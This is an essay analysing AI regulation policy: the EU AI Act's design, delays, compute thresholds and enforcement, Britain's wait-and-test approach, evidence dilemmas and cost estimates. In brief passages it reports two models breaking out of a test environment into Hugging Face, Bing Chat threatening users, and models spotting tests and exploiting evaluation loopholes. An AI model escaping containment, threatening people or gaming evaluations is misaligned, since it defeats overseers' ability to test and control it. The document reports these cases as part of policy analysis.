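When the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, some member states were already considering national rules. The Commission wanted to avoid a patchwork of laws, under which a company selling the same recruitment software in all 27 countries might have had to satisfy 27 governments. A similar patchwork formed in the United States, where California and New York already had their own AI laws by the time Congress was arguing about whether to override state laws.

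A single market is a reason to legislate early even if nobody fully understands AI, because national laws are harder to merge once companies have adapted to them. Sunak did not have this problem, because cities such as Leeds and Manchester were not going to write their own AI laws while he waited. The EU's decision to move first therefore does not show that he was wrong to wait.

The European Commission also wanted to protect people's rights. Its public guide to the law, *AI Act*, explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to tell whether the system treated her unfairly. This was already a problem in January 2021, when the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

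The EU also wanted legal certainty, so that companies would know what the law required before they invested. Its 2018 plan for AI had already called for an "appropriate and predictable" framework, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. But early rules provide certainty only if they stay the same, and the EU postponed a large part of the Act before that part applied.

In 2021 the Commission also considered a voluntary labelling scheme to let companies show that their AI met EU requirements. It chose instead to set binding rules for high-risk uses and leave other uses to voluntary codes. A label helps customers choose between products, but it does little to help job applicants, who do not choose the software used to screen their CVs.

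### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The dates below reflect the changes the EU made in 2026.

| Category | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Total ban, with some exceptions | February 2025 for most bans |
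| High risk, by use | Sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring credit | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system | December 2027 |
| High risk, in regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | The same | August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to the risk | – |
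| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep it secure | August 2025 |

Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It includes the bioweapons and cyberattacks that worried Sunak, but also dangers outside security, such as those to fundamental rights.

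A developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and red-team it. The EU thus made testing compulsory as part of a much broader law. The developer runs these tests itself and does not need a licence to release the model. But the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to fix problems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

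Lofgren had objected that California would require tests before anyone had agreed how to do them, which is what the EU did. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not asked for official standards on general-purpose models. It relied on a code of practice that experts had drafted with the industry's help. A company can sign the code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code is easier to change than the Act, but following it gives a company less legal protection than following an official standard would.

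### ChatGPT and the 2021 draft

The Commission's first draft categorised AI systems by their intended purpose. That works for software built to sort CVs, but ChatGPT can sort CVs, write poems or debug code, and OpenAI does not decide which of these a user will ask for. Under the draft, OpenAI might have had to do little more than tell people that they were talking to a machine.

The European Commission's 2021 draft is a strong example for opponents of early legislation, because the release of ChatGPT exposed a large gap in it nineteen months later. Sunak's question about writing laws for something people did not fully understand was already relevant in Brussels in 2021.

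But the draft could still be changed. Member states had begun adding provisions on general-purpose AI even before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models in June 2023. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the result as a parallel regime for general-purpose models alongside the original rules on uses of AI. It considers the compute thresholds a significant departure from the technology-neutral law that the Commission had planned.

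France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the EU from setting binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks came from the uses of AI rather than from the models. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with the American developers.

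The three governments made much the same argument as the British white paper, and it had the same weakness, because some dangers come from the model itself. Their worry about writing untested rules for a young industry was more reasonable, and the December agreement partly addressed it. Negotiators gave most general-purpose models fairly light duties and reserved the strict ones for models with systemic risk. They also kept the idea of a code, but backed it with legal duties.

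Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. Its duties for frontier developers began a year later, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The EU could move this quickly because it already had a bill to amend, though that bill had been badly wrong about general-purpose AI.

### High-risk rules without standards

The rules on high-risk uses were in the Act from the start, but they ran into more trouble than the ones added after ChatGPT. They rely on technical standards to turn a general duty, such as using suitable data, into steps that a company can follow. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards.

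National governments were late as well. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business outlet, notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervising the market. The deadline was August 2025.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) sets them out. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses by 16 months and those on AI in regulated products by a year. It also softened a duty to train staff in AI and extended some concessions for small businesses to slightly larger ones.

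Lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards and national authorities. The EU had set a date that its own institutions could not meet. The delay was not a case of technology overtaking the law, since employers were still using software to sort CVs and applicants still had reason to want protection from it. A comprehensive statute is more likely than a targeted one to miss its deadlines, because dozens of authorities and standards committees have to be ready at about the same time.

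The delay may not solve the problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". If the standards are late again, the Commission will face the same choice in 2027.

The omnibus also added a ban that better illustrates a law catching up with technology. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. Lawmakers cited the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. The Act already had a regulator and a system of penalties, so they did not need to create new ones.

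### A threshold from 2023

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a simple approximation gives the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

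Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the EU's threshold but 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in both California's SB 53 and Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. The model therefore falls under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not under SB 53. Both thresholds are round numbers, and models don't suddenly become dangerous at either one.

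Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, this amount was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the Llama model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months. The Act would not presume that this equally capable model had systemic risk.

Whether that matters depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that is far behind them should no longer be covered, and the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model is released. Anyone who wants the law to cover all models above a fixed level of danger has a reason to lower the threshold instead.

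The Commission can deal with this by designating a model below the compute threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that officials will have the staff to look at every candidate. He expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear cutoff.

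Computing used after the first stage of training makes the threshold less reliable. Developers now teach models to reason through problems in later stages, and Caputo thought the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training computation might need a very broad reading to include them. The Act's explanatory text helps clarify this by counting computing used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, but it does not count the computing a model uses to answer a question. A developer could therefore train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, let it work a hundred times longer on each hard problem, and stay below the threshold.

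Lawmakers foresaw some of this. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening negotiations on the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states can block such an act.

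The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The official text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

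The critics of early law are right about this threshold, which has become outdated even though it could be updated. The damage is limited, though, because the threshold has mostly erred by including too many models. Second-tier developers face extra paperwork, but the law still covers the leading developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post.

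The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by their consequences, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A break-in during testing might not have counted. If so, the definition was already too narrow for agents that can do alarming things before anyone gets hurt. Caputo had raised a related concern in 2025, that a law about "models" might fit poorly once systems and agents became important sources of risk.

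The AI Office began using its new powers soon afterwards. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

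The next day, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive wanted outside evaluators to check AI companies, and pointed out that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025. The Act doesn't go as far, since it lets companies run their own evaluations. But its duties to evaluate models, report incidents and secure models against theft had held up better than the threshold that triggers them, because they describe what a careful developer should do without prescribing a particular test.

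A larger doubt is whether the EU has enough people to check the answers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI has about a hundred technical experts but none of the AI Office's enforcement powers. The omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including permanent technical staff, but doesn't specify how many.

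As of early December 2026, the EU has binding rules for frontier developers and the power to enforce them. Its main rules on high-risk uses, which were central to the 2021 proposal, do not yet apply.

### Six years for the Online Safety Act

British ministers had their own example of a slow law in the Online Safety Act, which makes internet platforms responsible for dealing with illegal and harmful material. It became law in October 2023, the week of Sunak's Royal Society speech. Viscount Camrose said that AI could not wait that long because "things will have moved on a little bit in six years". He wanted the government to "produce very, very targeted regulation" when evidence showed a problem, and to keep doing so, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. He also compared fears about AI with fears about genetically modified food,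 where he thought governments had arguably imposed strict limits on something that turned out to be much safer than expected.

Critics, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drew the opposite lesson. They argued that if a law takes years to pass, a government should start before the evidence is clear, or it will still have no law for years after the evidence arrives.

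Camrose's six years begin with a consultation paper in October 2017. The government proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022. Parliament then took about 19 months to pass it. Ministers spent most of the six years deciding what they wanted, while prime ministers changed and different groups tried to reshape the bill. The communications regulator, Ofcom, then took until March 2025 to bring the first main duties on illegal material into force.

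Other AI laws allow a rough comparison:

| Law | First proposed | Became law | First main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | October 2017 | October 2023 | March 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021, for the Act as a whole | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Labour's testing law for frontier developers | November 2023 | Not by December 2026 | – |

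Camrose was right that narrow laws can pass much more quickly. California's SB 53 became law in less than nine months, and SB 1047 passed both houses in about seven before Newsom vetoed it. But SB 53 requires little of companies, and California's legislature does not have to reconcile 27 governments.

The record does not support the other half of Camrose's argument, that ministers should wait for evidence before starting. A narrow bill can pass quickly only once someone introduces it, and Labour's proposal, which was as targeted as Camrose could have wanted, still had not become law three years later.

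The EU started with a poor draft but had binding duties for frontier developers by August 2025. Starting early also made later changes quicker. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, while the Act took more than three years. However, a law that mostly postpones duties probably meets less resistance than one that creates them.

On balance, the critics are more convincing on timing and Camrose on scope, so a government worried about regulatory lag should start early and keep the law narrow. The genetically modified food example is a fair warning that early rules can be too strict and hard to remove, but it counts more against a ban than against a duty to test and report.

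### Laws that can change

A government can also write a law that is designed to be updated. One method is a framework law, in which the legislature decides who has to do what and leaves the details to a regulator. A British framework law could require frontier developers to let UK AISI test their models but leave the choice of tests to the institute, so ministers would not have to know in advance what a good test looks like. But a framework law also shifts power from elected politicians to officials, and the details can take a long time, as the wait for Ofcom shows.

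Secondary legislation lets ministers change parts of an existing law without a new one. Parliament can usually approve or reject such a change but not amend it. The EU's delegated acts serve a similar purpose, but they don't guarantee that a law will be kept up to date. The Commission was to update the threshold "when necessary", which let it decide when to act, and it neglected the threshold. Any option would have displeased somebody. Companies also plan around the threshold and may prefer an outdated one to one that keeps changing.

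Fixed reviews would make delay harder. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend reviewing compute thresholds regularly with the help of expert groups. Another study in the same collection proposes combining many benchmark results into a single measure of capability. That measure would be closer than compute to what the Act is meant to regulate, but like any capability test it needs a finished model.

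A sunset clause goes further and makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This protects against the mistake Camrose feared, since a bad rule would eventually expire by default, but deadlocked legislators could also let a good rule expire. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law since ChatGPT came out, so a federal law that needed renewing every three years could easily have lapsed over an unrelated dispute.

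It would be safer to put an expiry date on the threshold and keep the duties permanent. If the EU's figure of 10²⁵ had been set to expire in August 2026, and the Commission had been required to confirm or replace it by then, officials would have had to decide whether to keep it before they started enforcing it.

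## Does a government need test results before it can legislate well?

Even a law that officials can correct later needs a first version, and in 2023 Sunak doubted that anyone could write a sensible one. He made the point as a question and did not spell out his reasoning. A careful version would have four premises:

1. A good rule has to fit the risk.
2. Governments do not yet understand the risks of frontier AI.
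3. Testing will give them that understanding soon enough.
4. Waiting costs little in the meantime.

A government should test now and legislate later if it knows too little to legislate well, tests would help in time, and delay is not dangerous. Ministers mostly talked about how little they knew. Someone could agree with them about that and still want a law at once, because either of the other two conditions might not hold.

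### Rules that work without full understanding

Some industries have become safe even though nobody could predict exactly how they would fail. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives civil aviation and nuclear power as examples. Both are too complex for engineers to calculate every way a disaster could happen, and serious accidents are too rare for them to learn much from. Parson attributes the two industries' good safety records to layers of backup equipment, procedures and training that stop one failure from leading to another. He accepts that some of these precautions may be stricter than they would be if people understood the risks perfectly.

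A rule can therefore reduce a risk without fitting it closely. But these industries had advantages, including a small number of competent operators and almost no political opposition to strict control. Frontier developers are also few and competent, but strict control of them has many opponents. Parson counted AI among the hard cases because the name covers many different capabilities. A law aimed at "AI" may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

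How closely a rule must fit the risk also depends on how specific the rule is. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that tells developers which test to run. Like Sunak, they assume that people do not yet understand the risks well and that safety practices are still new. They conclude that governments should impose principles early, closely monitor how companies follow them, and urgently hire people who can judge the results, and that more specific rules can come later.

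A law that requires adequate precautions without specifying them works only if a regulator can recognise inadequate precautions before it knows enough to prescribe good ones. That seems plausible, since an inspector can notice that a company has no plan for a stolen model without knowing the best plan. But companies are less certain about what such a law requires, which was one of the problems with SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

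### What governments already knew

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute answered Sunak on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called the idea that people did not understand AI "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years explaining how it worked and identifying its social and ethical risks.

Mittelstadt also thought Sunak had the order wrong. He wanted governments to decide which values AI must respect and make companies build AI that respects them, rather than let companies build what they liked and then try to limit the harm. He pointed to discrimination law and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which had rules on automated processing of personal data. Legislators had written both without knowing how a modern AI model would work.

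He was right about many existing uses of AI, and so was Lord Holmes the following year. As Parson notes, a new technology can do harm in familiar ways, such as discrimination.

His examples are less helpful for the dangers that most worried Sunak. Nobody had decades of experience with models that could escape human control or help someone make a pathogen, and a general duty to respect people's rights gives a developer little guidance on preventing either. Parson found that governments have struggled most when scientists discovered a new cause of harm, such as chemicals that had seemed harmless but were destroying the ozone layer. Sunak's claim of ignorance was too broad, but it was fair for some of the risks his institute would test for.

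### The case for measuring AI

The best argument for building expertise first came two years before Sunak's speech, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because governments had no regular source of information about it. Officials convened experts when a problem arose, which was too slow. Governments do not manage the economy this way, because they have regular inflation figures.

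Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do, to notice changes. One example of such a measurement is NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to do much of the work themselves, so that the civil service would gain people who understood the technology and could advise other departments.

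"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", a 2021 paper, argued that governments should invest in measuring and monitoring AI systems. It predicted that if they didn't, AI would catch policymakers off guard and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". It also predicted that companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

This argument strongly supports an institute like UK AISI, but not delaying laws. Whittlestone and Clark expected better information to speed up regulation, and they suggested using it partly to check whether AI products complied with the rules. Their plan also relied on products that any customer could buy, while UK AISI wanted to see models before release.

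Testing also may not bring enough understanding in time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models can more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* adds that results can mislead when test conditions differ from the real world. If a government waits for mature tests, models may improve faster than the tests.

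Even a perfect test would not show which legal duty would best reduce the danger it found. A test also cannot provide past data on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, without such data to check them against, estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are meaningless. They use this to argue against acting on such estimates, but if they are right, it also makes little sense to wait for a reliable one.

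### What waiting costs

The Collingridge dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety applied to AI in 2023, comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change only while people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Later, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up, and by then whole industries depended on cars.

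Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and choose options that are quick and cheap to correct, although his dilemma is often treated as a reason to get better at prediction. He thought this advice was hardest to follow for technologies that need a lot of capital, long preparation and specialised infrastructure. Intense competition made it harder still by narrowing the choices people were willing to consider. Frontier AI has most of these features, including huge data centres and rival developers.

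His advice can apply to laws too. Parliament can repeal a useless reporting duty far more quickly than it can end a country's dependence on a few foreign models. In December 2026, Reynolds warned that a testing law might lead Britain to lose access to frontier models, a risk that had grown while ministers waited.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts whom governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence might adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can also entrench measures that don't work.

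Sunak could fairly have used that warning, because bad laws can be as hard to remove as bad technologies. But the two mistakes do not always do equal harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that early precautions are more likely to backfire but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. Its researchers would postpone work on some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, but expect this to be safe only if safety research speeds up as well.

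A minister who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe has to justify delaying legislation. Sunak's best reply would have been that the models of 2023 were not yet that dangerous, so a year or two of study would do little harm. That is reasonable if a government uses the time to prepare a law and can pass it before models become that dangerous, but Britain still had no such law three years later.

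*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, before developers build systems that can automate AI research, governments should know when to restrain AI. It acknowledges that predicting AI threats is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. It still calls for compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, because otherwise a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

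### Is a lack of evidence a reason to legislate?

In contrast to Sunak, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get.

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a duty to keep records, some of the evidence may never exist.

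Published research can also mislead. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and a system can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information.

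A February 2025 count covered 15 AI measures, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, and protecting whistleblowers. By that count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one in full, setting up a testing institute.

Casper and colleagues criticised, among others, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They found its proposals too vague to tell when anyone had carried them out. They also objected that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list, and compared some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These affiliations are a reason to examine the argument carefully,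 but they don't refute it.

This criticism may overstate the position of Bommasani's group, which wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". That would include a ban but probably not a requirement to fill in a form. The group also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as internet search. A law that restricts a model will achieve little if people can easily find the same instructions elsewhere.

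By July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors had moved closer to their critics. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay action. They recommended making large AI companies disclose their safety practices and test results, and legally protecting outsiders who test models in good faith. They suggested agreeing in advance what governments will do if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond. Britain's five conditions for legislating were too vague to make that possible.

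The two groups still disagreed about testing and compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent assessments. Bommasani and colleagues also warned against relying entirely on compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues thought a crude threshold was good enough for a reporting requirement, since its mistakes would usually result in some unnecessary paperwork.

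Companies might object that such duties are burdensome or will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers had already promised to do much of this work. If the reports did lead to stricter laws, it would be because legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

A better objection is that reports are useful only if somebody in government can understand them. Whittlestone and Clark's case for expertise is strongest on this point. A government with a reporting law and no experts would collect documents it could not judge. UK AISI had the opposite problem of having experts but no reporting law.

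### How much does each rule require lawmakers to know?

Casper and colleagues' two categories are helpful, but some process rules still require a lot of knowledge. For example, a law that prescribes a particular safety test is a process rule, but it can fail badly if the test is poor. A more useful question is what lawmakers must know before adopting a rule, and what happens if they are wrong.

| Rule | What lawmakers must know first | If they get it wrong |
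|---|---|---|
| Register large training runs | Roughly how much computing frontier models need | Unnecessary forms, or some missed models |
| Report serious incidents | Which kinds of event matter | Trivial reports, or silence about important events |
| Give state testers access | Who can test models and keep them secure | Delays or leaks |
| Pass a particular test before release | That the test reliably detects the danger | Dangerous models pass, or safe ones fail |
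| Keep a capability below a fixed limit | How much of the capability is too much | The limit blocks useful models or permits dangerous ones |

Rules on registration and incident reporting still require some judgement. The EU's compute threshold went out of date, and its definition of a serious incident may have been too narrow to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. But legislators can correct such mistakes, and even a slightly wrong registration rule gives officials information they would otherwise lack.

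Writing an immature test into law is riskier, because developers can train a model to pass it and the public may take a pass as proof of safety. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules become outdated quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes. Sunak's caution therefore applies much better to the last two rules in the table than to the first three.

### What happened with medicines

The United States had a similar argument about medicines. In 1933 reformers introduced a Senate bill to replace the country's 1906 drug law, but it stalled in Congress. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it. The solvent was a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress replaced the 1906 law the following year. The FDA says the new law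 required manufacturers, for the first time, to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

US drug law made each company provide evidence about its own product, so Congress did not need to understand drugs that had yet to be invented. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data. Global Health NOW reports that the company withdrew its application in late 1961, after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market without having to prove that it was dangerous.

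In 1962 Congress added a requirement to show, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that new drugs worked. It did not prescribe the details of those studies, and the FDA has refined the standard ever since. The number of clinical trials then rose sharply, according to Global Health NOW, so much of the evidence came after the requirement.

The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the law also led to a review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. In those years the FDA had approved drugs only for safety, and companies had no legal duty to find out whether they worked. The National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections* records that 180 specialists in thirty panels evaluated the drugs. The FDA eventually found that about a third of the new drugs from those years were ineffective.

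The comparison has limits. Scientists in 1937 knew how to test a solvent for toxicity, while AI evaluators have no equally dependable test for many of the dangers they study. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a drug does not. The FDA took until 1984 to complete 98% of its review, when some of those drugs had been on sale for more than forty years. Developers replace frontier models within months, so if a law required them to produce evidence, the government would need skilled testers from the day the law took effect.

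## Would binding rules have held back innovation?

British and American officials feared that binding rules for AI developers would cost more than they were worth. Congress had imposed similar duties on drug companies when it made them prove that their products worked, and the companies had to pay for the trials. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this economic argument than for others.

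### The case governments made

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the March 2023 white paper that legislating too early risked "placing undue burdens on businesses". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which accompanied the white paper, estimated that firms with fewer than 50 staff would bear 70% of the direct costs to Britain's AI businesses, although they earned only 29% of the industry's revenue. Small firms would bear more than their share because they need almost as long as large ones to read and understand a new law.

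Officials also thought rules could drive companies away. Businesses had told the government's consultants that they expected investment to go where compliance was cheapest and the law banned the least. Officials hoped that heavy regulation elsewhere would send some of that investment to Britain.

In the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also warned that rigid early rules could make it harder to respond to later advances. Officials cited the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before ChatGPT came out and which they said was now "very hard to change". This was a poor prediction, since EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models nine months later. The EU's compute threshold, which did go out of date, would have been a better example.

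In the United States, the argument was more about foreign rivals. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws described a race with adversaries, of which China is the most important. He wrote that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

But China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Those rules are largely about political content, and Chinese developers have built strong models under them. Whether a law would make America lose its lead also depends on what the law requires. Reporting a training run takes some staff time but does not delay the model. A compulsory 90-day review before release could matter a great deal if a rival were only a few months behind.

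### Where the £834 million came from

The British government's main numerical evidence was a comparison of three policies. Ministers preferred the second.

| | Voluntary principles | Legal duty on regulators | EU-style law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies that would act | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Companies using AI that would act | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Compliance cost per AI system, compared with the EU's law | 10% | 10% | 100% |
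| Yearly cost to business | £18.4 million | £29.7 million | £834.3 million |

An EU-style law appears to cost 28 times as much as the policy ministers preferred, but most of that difference comes from the assumptions in the first three rows of the table. The law is assumed to cost ten times as much per system. It is also assumed to affect 100% of companies that sell AI instead of 80%, which makes it 12.5 times as expensive for them. For companies that use AI, it is assumed to affect four times as many, which makes it 40 times as expensive. The officials' sample calculation for 2023 has these ratios, with £48.8 million against £3.9 million for sellers and £512.8 million against £12.8 million for users.

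A law that gave companies no new duties would probably cost them less, but nobody had measured how much less. Officials acknowledged that they lacked sufficient evidence for some of their assumptions.

The benefits are even less certain. Officials estimated that an EU-style law would cost £7.6 billion over ten years and bring benefits of £57 million. They counted as benefits only the extra profit that AI companies might make if the public trusted AI more. They did not estimate the monetary value of preventing harm, although they judged that an EU-style law would prevent the most harm. Even the policy they preferred had an estimated net loss of £351 million. Because these figures leave out the value of preventing harm, they cannot show whether either policy was worth its cost.

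Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) describes its results as indicative and warns against reading the numbers without the discussion of harm. The consultancy expected bans on particular AI systems to reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. That is a reason to be careful about bans, but a weak argument against a duty to test a model and report the results.

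### The €31 billion estimate

The EU's AI Act prompted a similar dispute. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated compliance costs from the time staff would spend on each duty. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years.

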